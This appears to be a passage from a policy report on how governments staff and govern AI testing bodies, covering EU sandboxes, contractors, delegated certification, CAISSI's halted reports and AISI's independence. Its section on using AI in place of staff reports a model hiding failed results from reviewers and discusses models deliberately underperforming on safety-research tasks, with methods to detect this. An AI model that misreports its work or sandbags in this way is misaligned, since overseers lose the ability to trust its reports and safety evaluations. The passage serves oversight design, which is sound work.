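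The Commission can start legal proceedings against a government that misses the deadline. This may get a law passed, but it won't supply engineers. The delay of the main high-risk rules until December 2027 gives countries more time, though the Act's bans on the most harmful uses already apply. Countries that start late can at least learn from the others. Uuk reports that member states compared their experience of market surveillance and regulatory sandboxes at a meeting of the AI Board in November.

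### The expertise that sandboxes demand

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial of a new product, usually for a limited time. It differs from the isolated computer environment, also called a sandbox, in which testers run AI agents. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first regulatory sandbox for financial products in 2016 and accepted 50 of the 146 companies that applied to its first two rounds. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act required every member state to have a sandbox for AI by 2 August 2026.

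Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, points out that this requires national authorities to encourage innovation, explain the law, supervise companies and enforce the rules at the same time. The Act's requirements also cover accuracy, cybersecurity, human oversight and fundamental rights, so a trial of hiring software might need a statistician, a security engineer and a lawyer who knows discrimination law.

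If a six-month trial took half the working time of each of two technical specialists and a quarter of a lawyer's, it would use about 0.6 of a person's working year, so 20 trials a year would need 12 or 13 full-time staff. An authority with the 100 posts that Germany proposed could manage that, but one with ten posts could not, even though the Act expects authorities to keep up with demand.

Companies may not want to join the Act's sandboxes. Ahern notes that the sandboxes can't relax the rules, and that completing a trial doesn't give a company a legal presumption that its product complies. The company also has to show confidential work to the body that may later punish it. Ahern worries that companies will choose the country with the most lenient interpretation of the rules, and wants the Commission and the AI Board to coordinate the national schemes.

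World Bank research found that sandboxes use a lot of staff to help a few companies, while simpler advice services can help many more. Sandboxes can still be valuable training for regulators. In 2024, Britain's medicines regulator chose five products for the first round of AI Airlock, its sandbox for medical AI. Officials can learn from these products what evidence to ask the next company for, though five are too few to show what is happening across the market.

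### Contractors and third-party evaluators

Governments can buy expertise from outside organisations when they can't hire it themselves. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI agents, employs about 30 people and offers technical staff $200,000 to $340,000 a year, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. That is well above what AISI or the AI Office pays. METR can also concentrate on one group of dangers, while the AI Office has to cover every group.

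The American centre, CAISSI, has worked with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and supplies training data, since February 2025 under a joint research agreement. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the first result, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale published in October. The questions cover knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses, such as a process that could make either a useful or a harmful substance. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

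Scale tested about 30 frontier models. A typical model answered half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. With 600 questions, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so the gap between the best model and a typical one is unlikely to be chance. The models rated the danger of questions differently from experts, and they usually answered even when they had identified a possible harmful use.

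The division of labour was sensible. The government chose chemistry, Scale supplied people who could write a large test, and Scale's policy chief told FedScoop that policy decisions had to remain with the government. Keeping the questions private makes it harder for developers to train models on them. But the first test took 20 months, and a model's correct answers don't show how much it would help a novice. Measuring that directly would require a human-uplift trial.

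Scale also has a conflict of interest. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought a 49% stake in the company in 2025, without voting rights. Nobody has shown that the conflict affected DualChem, but the government still needs to know who can see the private questions, and it should be able to rerun the test on Meta's models without Scale's help.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research and development centres instead. Universities and non-profits run these centres, which work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. Examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and staff who know AI and cyber security, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from developers.

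Under this proposal, a research centre would assess the evidence on whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and federal officials with security clearance would make the final decision. The proposal follows the example of FedRAMP, the programme through which US agencies approve cloud services. Cloud companies usually hire and pay their own FedRAMP assessors, a conflict of interest that the proposal avoids.

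The research centres would be more independent of developers than of the government. They would check the judgments of the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, and the department would also sponsor their contracts. The centres could catch a technical mistake, but might hesitate to tell the department that its whole approach was wrong. Adding another assessor also takes time, and officials have only 30 days with a model.

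The EU has gone further in buying evaluations. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender in six parts, five of which cover specific types of risk, such as cyber-attacks or loss of control. If the money were split equally over three years, each part would get about €500,000 a year, enough to pay three or four specialists €150,000 each. Contractors can add skills to the AI Office, but at this price they can't replace in-house staff.

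FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the group working on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The group will develop scenarios, build tests and assess models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). According to AuftragSelect's *artificial intelligence act*, the tender called for new tools that would be private to the Commission.

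The contractors will also produce thresholds, which could influence how much danger officials accept. Specialists can estimate how much a model helps a novice make a pathogen, but deciding how much help is too much is a political judgment. Officials who simply adopted a contractor's threshold would leave that judgment to someone voters can't remove.

One member of the group, SecureBio (2026), had already won a contract from the American centre. It will adapt existing tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, for the AI Office. It will also write new ones and measure how well human experts do on the tests. Two governments can save money by using the same specialists, but if SecureBio overlooks a route to a biological weapon, both may overlook it.

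The 60 experts on the EU's scientific panel can advise national authorities as well as the AI Office, and they can issue a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. An alert can lead the Commission to evaluate a model. Members may not work for a developer or have a contract with one, and their declarations of interests are public, as Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reported.

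Few experts are available for such work. The European Commission lists Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, among the panel's members. He may be an excellent choice, and the rules mainly concern ties to developers. But when the panel discusses biological or chemical tests, the AI Office should ask members with no connection to the contractors to judge the contractors' work.

Outside evaluators who work without a government contract depend on developers' permission, and a company could close their accounts or threaten to sue when they try to break its safeguards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends "safe harbors", which would protect evaluators who follow agreed rules. A safe harbour costs the government little and lets more people look for faults, but it doesn't require anyone to look for the faults that worry officials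 most.

Tests can still be dangerous when a contractor runs them, as Anthropic learned when its outside partner made a configuration error. A government that buys tests needs engineers who can inspect the test environment before anyone runs a dangerous model in it.

### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would give private organisations a much larger role. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that governments set the results they want, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire a licensed regulator, which would write detailed rules and check that its clients followed them. Governments would monitor the regulators and could take away their licences.

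Private regulators could pay market salaries and change their rules without waiting for a legislature. They would also compete, so one that found a cheaper way to detect a danger could win clients. Private regulation might suit dangers that occur often enough to measure. For example, if the government wanted fewer than one serious fault per million automated medical summaries, it could sample the summaries and see which regulators' clients met the target.

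The proposal is less convincing for rare disasters. Suppose a careful private regulator approves one catastrophic model in every 1,000 approvals and a careless one approves one in every 100. If each approves ten models, there is about a 90% chance that neither will have approved a catastrophic one. The government could not tell them apart by their results, and developers would be tempted to choose the careless regulator because it was cheaper and faster.

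Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them and could take their business elsewhere. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Hadfield and Clark know that competition can lower standards, and they rely on government oversight to prevent that. But to judge a private regulator before a disaster, officials would have to examine its methods, which would take much of the expertise the scheme was supposed to let them do without.

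### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated much of its certification work to employees of aircraft manufacturers, who check designs on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays them. Flying became extremely safe under this system, so delegation can work. The manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, and the FAA could never hire enough people to check every part.

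It failed with the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor at a time and could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings set it off repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing first planned for its MCAS software to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, but during development it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software operate at lower speeds. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about the extension to low speeds, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials.

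The FAA was also poorly placed to notice, with 42 people overseeing about 1,500 Boeing employees who did delegated work. Some of those employees felt their loyalties were divided. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, which congressional investigators later published, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

Delegation is therefore most dangerous when the testers depend on the company seeking approval, and when the regulator can't learn of important changes on its own. Both conditions could easily arise in AI. A developer might adjust a model after a contractor has tested it, as Boeing changed MCAS, and describe the change as minor. Testers who rely on the developer for their next contract would have a reason to accept that description.

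In 2020, Congress tightened the system by requiring manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information and the FAA to approve the individual employees who do delegated work. An AI law could similarly require developers to report every significant change after a test, and forbid them to choose or dismiss the tester. But someone in government would still have to recognise which changes are significant.

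Other governments had relied on the FAA too. After the second crash, China and the EU grounded the MAX before the United States did. Europe's aviation regulator then did its own review and let the aircraft return in January 2021, two months after the FAA. European officials could disagree with the FAA only because they had kept engineers who could examine the aircraft themselves.

### Testing with other governments

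In 2024, ten governments, including the UK, the US, Japan, Kenya and the EU, formed an international network of AI institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare methods and run tests together, so a small institute can contribute usefully without copying everything AISI does.

Testing models in different languages is a good example of work that benefits from sharing. In 2025 the network published a joint test of two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Malay. No single institute is likely to have native speakers of all ten who can also judge dangerous answers. The test found that the models' safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, and that AI graders still needed human checks.

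In December 2024, the British and American institutes published a joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 model. It solved 45% of the American team's 40 cyber tasks, compared with 35% for the best older model. But on the British team's apprentice-level tasks, o1 solved 36%, compared with 46% for the best older model.

Either team's results alone might have misled ministers about whether o1 was better at hacking. In the American tests, o1 led by only four tasks, and the British team used mostly private tasks while the American team used public ones. Publishing both sets of results made the uncertainty visible. Two governments that split the work completely, with one testing cyber-attacks and the other biology, would save more money but lose this check.

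Cooperation is hardest where the information is most sensitive. A developer may let one government test an unreleased model without agreeing to let officials share the results. Governments can share tests based on secret knowledge of weapons only with close allies, if with anyone. If every institute tests the same developer-supplied version of a model, they may also all miss the same hidden change.

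Politics also limits cooperation. President Trump has dismissed existential risks from AI as a "hoax", and the US government opposes international regulation, according to Uuk. The EU has nonetheless backed a plan for an international organisation to monitor AI safety. Finland and Norway are leading the effort, which another 20 countries have joined. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen has also called for closer cooperation among national safety organisations. An international body could pool money and experts, but it would struggle to get access to new models if the United States, where most leading developers are based, stayed out.

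On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered other countries AISI's capabilities and expertise. His office said the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which would include checks by independent experts.

AISI can share some things with almost no extra resources, such as Inspect, its published software for running evaluations. Lending staff would take far more. If ten governments each borrowed three of the roughly 90 technical staff that AISI had in 2025, it would lose a third of them. It also can't promise other countries access to unreleased models, because it has no right to that access itself.

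The compact would be most useful if it committed governments to something they could check, such as reporting serious incidents to one another within a few days. Under a general promise of independent testing, countries without their own testers would depend on AISI or the developers. Those countries would still need a few people who could read AISI's report and ask whether it applied to their own hospitals, languages and power stations.

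### Using AI in place of staff

AI can already do some testing work that would be impractical for people. After its July incident, AISI searched nearly four million messages in old test records. At 30 seconds each, reading them all would take about 33,000 hours, or a year's work for 20 people. AI can also draft test questions, write software and check long answers against a marking scheme. For a centre with a few dozen staff, this may help more than any likely budget increase.

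But the AI has to do the work honestly. In the evaluation Faisal reported, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers. A model could also do a job badly without disclosing it, perhaps because it objected to the job's purpose, and hand in something that looked finished.

Suppose officials give a model two matched sets of coding tasks, describing one as safety research and the other as research to make AI more capable. If the model completes 10% of the first set and 16% of the second, its completion rate is more than a third lower on the tasks described as safety research. Officials who saw only the 10% might conclude that the tasks were hard.

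Testing institutes would be especially vulnerable to this problem, because they need help with work that a model might object to, such as breaking safeguards and building tests of dangerous abilities. If the model openly refused, they would lose some time, but if it secretly did the work badly, they could report that a model is safe when nobody has really tested it.

A small team would struggle to notice such a gap in its daily work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 16% to 10%, it would need about 490 independent items under each description. A government could test for such a gap by occasionally giving its AI identical tasks with different stated purposes.

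Officials could also hide known faults in the material the AI checks. If they put 50 rule violations into a set of test records and the AI finds 45, it has probably found between 78% and 97% of similar violations, so officials can estimate how many it missed elsewhere. The hidden faults have to resemble real ones, and people who understand the tests have to write them.

Using a model from one developer to check a model from another reduces the conflict of interest, although models trained on similar data may share weaknesses. For classified work, officials could run an open-weight model on their own machines, though it will be somewhat less capable than the best closed models. In either case, a person should read a random sample of the records, including those in which the AI found nothing.

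### What a government can hand over

Nuclear regulators expect the operator of a nuclear plant to be an "intelligent customer" when it buys expert work, meaning that it knows what it needs, understands the work and can judge the result. A government that buys AI evaluations needs the same abilities.

| Task | Who else can do it | What the government needs to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising AI products in one sector | Existing regulators | Model specialists whom all the regulators can consult |
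| Writing test questions | Contractors, universities and, with checks, AI | The choice of dangers, private copies of the questions, and specialists who can spot what is missing |
| Running automated tests | Contractors and partner institutes | Full records, and the staff and equipment to repeat a sample |
| Reading test records | AI | People who can hide known faults in the records and check a random sample |
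| Deciding how much danger to accept and what to do about it | Nobody outside government, though others can advise | Officials who understand the evidence and answer to ministers |

A government can check much of a contractor's work by repeating a small part of it. If 20 of a contractor's 200 results are wrong and officials repeat 20 at random, they have about an 89% chance of finding at least one error. If only four are wrong, the chance falls to about 35%, so officials should also repeat some results chosen because a mistake in them would matter most. They can't repeat any results unless the contract gives them the test software and full records.

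Officials also need recent experience testing models themselves. Someone who has spent weeks drawing out a model's abilities will notice when a contractor stopped testing too early, while someone who has only managed contracts may see just a low score. A government could therefore keep one demanding test in each field for its own staff, even if a contractor could do it more cheaply.

This core team would take up much of a small budget. Suppose it needs three specialists in each of four fields, plus eight engineers, statisticians and managers. At $300,000 each, these 20 people would cost $6 million a year. That would leave CAISSI only $4 million of its $10 million for contractors and computing power.

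## Who the testing bodies answer to and what they may publish

A testing body with enough money, skilled staff and good access can still fail to protect anyone if officials rewrite its findings, keep them secret or decide without them.

Philip Cooney, a former oil industry lobbyist, was chief of staff at the White House Council on Environmental Quality under President George W. Bush. In 2002 and 2003 he edited government reports on climate change so that the science looked less certain. The scientists had done their work properly, but readers got a distorted account of it. Cooney resigned in 2005, after *The New York Times* revealed the edits, and ExxonMobil hired him.

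Officials can also mislead the public by choosing which reports to publish. Suppose a centre tests ten models and finds serious faults in three, and ministers publish only the seven favourable reports. Each published report is accurate, but readers will conclude that the tests never find anything serious.

Even an accurate finding that reaches the right people may have no effect. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the American centre seems to have tested the technology only days before, but that its results had little influence. The decision came from a struggle among White House advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

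A testing body is independent of ministers if politicians can't dismiss its director or rewrite its reports because they dislike a result. It is independent of developers if a company can't punish an unwelcome finding by withholding its next model. It is free to publish if the testers, or a rule fixed in advance, decide what the public sees. A body that takes no company money can still have to keep quiet when a minister tells it to.

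### CAISSI's leaders and its halted reports

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the centre, then still called CAISI, but he was out after four days. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, a department official said it had decided to go in another direction while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. Transformer reported that the White House intervened to remove him, partly because it disliked Anthropic. Both accounts may be true, since the department could have been following the White House's wishes.

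Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, succeeded him. In May, as the centre expanded its testing agreements with companies, Fall called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). That month, without explanation, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website on agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI.

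On 9 June *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, identified one of those officials as Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The centre was expected to keep testing models and sharing results inside government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

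Senator Ted Budd objected within three weeks. Budd (2026) accepted the administration's security concerns but asked it to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help outside researchers and companies, and that the centre's work on Chinese models had warned businesses about unsafe products. Because Budd is a Republican, the complaint is harder to dismiss as partisan.

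Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a new director within weeks (*Scoop*, 2026). Sixteen weeks later there was still no permanent director, and Arvind Raman, who runs all of NIST, was doing the job as well as his own.

According to NIST's list, the centre still published several items after June, including assessments of Chinese models and guidance for developers. The most substantial is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), released on 23 July. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The assessment came out four days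 before the deadline its developer had set for releasing the weights, so defenders could prepare before anyone could download the model.

The pause therefore seems to apply mainly to reports on American models. That leaves the public with more government information about foreign products than about the American ones that many people use at work. Even the assessments of Chinese models may have become narrower. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited reporting that the centre no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in those models, although Trump's AI Action Plan had asked for such research.

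On 13 August, Khanna (2026) wrote to the commerce secretary and gave him until 1 September to justify the changes of director, the deleted documents and the blocked reports. Khanna treats Fall's departure as another White House dismissal, which goes further than the public evidence. Ten days earlier, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand had asked for the administration's policy on limiting access to advanced models, as MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026) reported. They addressed their letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) to six officials in three departments and the White House, which suggests that it was hard to tell who was in charge.

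### Reporting to the White House

In November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said that Trump had established a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked his science advisers for a report on AI's risks.

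Critics fear that the White House will alter or soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

The decision on Mythos partly supports the optimists, because the centre had good technical staff but little influence on the people who made the decision. Testers can also work closely with a leader and still publish. In Britain, AISI continued to publish while its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also advising the prime minister.

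But Leung held a public post with a title, whereas the American arrangement is informal. The president has always had authority over the centre through the commerce secretary, a presidential appointee, but a formal chain of command at least shows who gave an order. The commerce secretary and the director of NIST regularly testify to Congress, while White House aides rarely do. If an aide asked the centre to drop a paragraph, legislators might never find out whom to question.

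The promised benefits had not appeared by November either. The centre had no permanent director, and the administration had made its request for a larger budget before the new arrangement. Political interference is the better-supported explanation so far, mainly because officials had already stopped the reports, although nobody has produced evidence that the White House changed a finding.

### The unpublished framework and the NSA's double role

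The administration finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released it. Companies that take part presumably know the rules, but their customers don't, so a hospital that hears the government has reviewed a model can't tell whether officials spent a month testing it without safeguards or two days using the ordinary product.

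The National Security Agency (NSA) has an unusually large role in this system. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no outside expert can catch an error, because the NSA both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. Budd adds that the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

If the agency sets the threshold too high, a dangerous model could fall just below it. The officials who set the threshold would also apply it, and they would treat the result as correct. Outsiders could notice the error only if they knew the threshold or had tested the model themselves.

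The NSA's involvement in encryption standards shows how a second opinion can help. In 2006 NIST approved a standard containing Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted. A year later, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose the generator's constants could have built in a back door that would let them predict its output. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014, after leaked documents strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had built in such a back door. Outside advisers told NIST to strengthen its cryptographic expertise so that it could judge the NSA's advice independently.

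The Microsoft researchers found the weakness because NIST had published the algorithm. No outsider can examine a classified AI test in the same way.

The agency has a reasonable claim to its role because it has some of the government's best hackers and a second assessor would add delay. But it also gathers foreign intelligence, often by exploiting software flaws, so it may value a model's hacking ability as well as fear it. This is another reason to let the research centres that the Federation proposes check the agency's judgments.

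The Federation also criticises the lack of public criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get models early. It wants NIST to publish criteria based on what the partners do, after consulting the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Early access could be worth a lot to a security company, which could repair its customers' systems before its rivals had seen the model. Without published criteria, nobody outside government can tell whether a partner was chosen for good reasons or as a favour.

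### What officials have good reason to keep secret

Criminals can learn from a detailed report on a dangerous model which model to use and which tools improve its performance. Details of biological tests may also reveal what the government knows about weapons. According to Gizmodo's summary, the June pause followed growing concern that models such as Mythos could assist cyber-attacks or biological weapons development. Budd also worried about foreign governments stealing American technology or corrupting the data that models learn from.

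These reasons apply to some information much more than to the rest:

| Information | Reason for secrecy | What officials could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | They may reveal state secrets, and developers could train models on them | The subjects, the number of tasks and the method of marking |
| A flaw that nobody has fixed | Attackers could use it | A short warning at once and a full account after the repair |
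| The threshold for a covered model | A developer could keep a model's score just below it | Who decides, who checks the decision and how many models have qualified |
| The review procedure and criteria for partners | Little, once officials remove names and technical details | Nearly all of it |

The administration has shown that it can write publicly about sensitive matters. In October the centre, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for companies whose agents misbehave during training or testing. The practices, set out in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), include notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The administration could be similarly open by publishing the procedure it uses to review companies' models.

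Delaying publication is often better than keeping findings secret permanently. Security researchers commonly give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. A testing institute could use a similar default and let officials extend the deadline only if they give written reasons. This would keep dangerous details secret while they could still do harm, and prevent officials from suppressing a report because it is embarrassing.

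### AISI's dependence on ministers and developers

AISI developed as a directorate of DSIT, so its staff are civil servants who work for ministers. It has no legal right to publish its findings. By September 2026 the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, held his post in both the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. A department that wants AI companies to invest in Britain may not always welcome unfavourable findings about their products.

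So far AISI has published some very unwelcome material, including a detailed account of how agents in its own tests attacked real people. The prime minister released the directors' warning about losing control of AI the day after they wrote it. But the decision was his, and a prime minister who disliked such a letter could have withheld it.

Developers can limit AISI's work more than ministers have chosen to, because they can refuse it access to their models. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 a committee of MPs found that some companies had not let the institute test their models before release, and asked the next government to name them. Naming a company might embarrass it into cooperating, but it might also lead the company to cut off contact, and AISI would lose access.

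Some of AISI's findings reach the public through the companies. Transformer noted that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their models listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the American centre. This shows that the British testers did useful work before release. It also means readers may learn of a fault from a description written by the company responsible for it.

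The British government has changed its emphasis on giving AISI legal powers. Asked in March 2025 about regulatory powers for the institute, the minister Feryal Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, restated the government's ambition to legislate on the most powerful systems. Asked directly about statutory powers in July, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI where people use it. Baroness Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave much the same answer in October. According to Westminster Brief, Narayan was still describing AISI in May 2026 as a source of expertise inside government, with regulation at the point of use.

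That policy leaves open who should act if AISI finds a danger in a general-purpose model that no sector has used yet. By October 2026, the journalist Ros Taylor (2026) was describing AISI in *The UK's AI Security Institute* as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder.

### Whether a tester should also be a regulator

If AISI could order developers to hand over models and fix faults, it would no longer depend on their goodwill, but companies might be less candid with a body that could punish them. A body that approves a model also has a reason to defend that approval, because if its staff later found a serious fault, they would have to admit that they had missed it.

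American transport policy separates investigation from regulation. In the 1970s Congress moved the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, out of the Department of Transportation so that it could criticise the department freely. The board can demand evidence and publish its conclusions, but it can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft. The transportation secretary has to answer its recommendations within 90 days.

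Britain has a model for AI testing bodies in the Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes economic forecasts but can't set taxes. A 2011 law gives the office a right to government information and complete discretion over how it does its work. The chancellor needs the consent of a House of Commons committee to appoint or dismiss the office's chair.

A similar law could give AISI the right to test models before release and a duty to publish its findings, while a separate regulator decided what companies had to change. AISI would keep most of the advantages of a research institute. This would work only if the regulator had to respond to the findings, because otherwise ministers could still ignore AISI, even though it would be better protected.

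The American debate is moving in a similar direction. The House bill to write the centre into law would also order a study of whether to move it out of NIST, Transformer reported. Some legislators have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, State or War, because NIST is part of the Commerce Department, whose job of promoting growth may conflict with safety. An earlier draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have had the centre license private auditors. Developers would have had to use one but could have ignored its recommendations.

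A law would stop a commerce secretary from abolishing or redefining the centre by announcement. It would not by itself make the centre independent, because it could still leave the White House free to choose the director and block the reports.

### The AI Office's place in the European Commission

The AI Office has a basis in law, but it is part of the Commission's digital department rather than a separate agency. The Commission takes the formal decisions on fines. The AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, but the AI Office works for political leaders who also negotiate trade agreements and promote European AI. Some of the office's units support innovation.

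Trade disputes can delay enforcement. In September 2025 the European Commission held back a fine on Google over its advertising business after the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, raised objections during a tariff dispute with Washington, according to press reports. The Commission fined the company €2.95 billion a few days later. The delay did little harm in an advertising case, but it could matter more if officials wanted to restrict a dangerous AI model before its launch.

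The office has some protections that the two institutes lack: legal duties, the courts, and a scientific panel that can warn of a danger even when officials would rather wait. These do more to stop the Commission from acting unfairly than to make it act. A company can challenge a fine in court at once, but a member of the public has no comparable way to contest the Commission's failure to open an investigation.

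### How capture works

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees, with or without bribery. Dickinson draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who explained why small groups with a lot at stake tend to defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule costs one developer £50 million a year and saves each of 68 million people £1. The rule saves more than it costs, but the developer will hire lobbyists to fight it, and almost nobody will take the time to defend it for the sake of £1.

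Relying on industry for information increases the risk that a testing body will be captured by it, and CAISI's official role adds to that risk. NIST describes CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government, so the same small team has to maintain good relations with companies and look for faults in their products.

Voluntary access gives an institute a reason to soften its public reports, even if the company never threatens it. Suppose early access to the company's models lets the institute find four serious faults a year, and a harsh report carries a 30% risk of losing that access for a year. Publishing the report would then leave an average of 1.2 more faults undiscovered, so a conscientious director might soften it to protect the public. A legal right of access would let the institute publish without this risk.

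The prospect of a job in industry or a company's gifts to the government can have a similar effect. But companies can also bypass the testers by influencing the officials above them. The business leaders who influenced the decision on Mythos did not need to persuade anyone at the centre. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that the administration was susceptible to outside interests, which undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI. Protecting testers from ministerial interference therefore also helps to limit developers' influence over them.

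It can also protect developers. If the White House removed Burns because it disliked Anthropic, other companies have reason to wonder whether officials would treat their models fairly after a political dispute.

Dickinson, who would prefer fewer special rules, warns that when formal rulemaking becomes too slow, agencies turn to guidance and informal enforcement, which are less transparent and harder to hold to account. A secret voluntary framework and an informal reporting line have the same faults. American AI testing has operated without a statute, and this has not kept politics or industry out of it.

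### How well the safeguards work

A fixed term would make it harder to dismiss a director after four days, but American law limits how much protection Congress can give. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the sole head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. Congress might be able to give more protection to the director of a testing centre with no enforcement powers. Procedural protections can also fail. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before removing an inspector general, but in January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen without following this procedure. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

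Published methods make findings harder to alter. The Kimi K3 assessment used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University, so another laboratory can repeat that part and compare the scores. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the centre's draft guidance on measuring uplift, which goes further by inviting criticism of the methods themselves. But a public method is of little use if officials never publish the results, and other laboratories can repeat a test only if they have access to the same model.

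Rules on shares and former employers can limit private conflicts of interest, but they don't cover instructions from a politician who owns no shares. A testing body could address this by recording every request to change or delay a report, and who made it, and giving the record to legislators each year.

Legislators then have to use what they receive. Khanna's party was in the minority in the House, so he could ask questions but could not issue a subpoena on his own. British MPs have had trouble even arranging a meeting. In September Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request to meet, and had then offered a date when members were away. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) said this was no way for a public institution to work with Parliament. AISI was dealing with its testing incident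 for much of that time, which may explain the delay but also made the questions more urgent.

Secret test results can still be scrutinized. The congressional intelligence committees already oversee the NSA's classified work, and they could receive the full AI test results and a list of every report that officials had withheld. The committees would need their own technical staff to understand the results.
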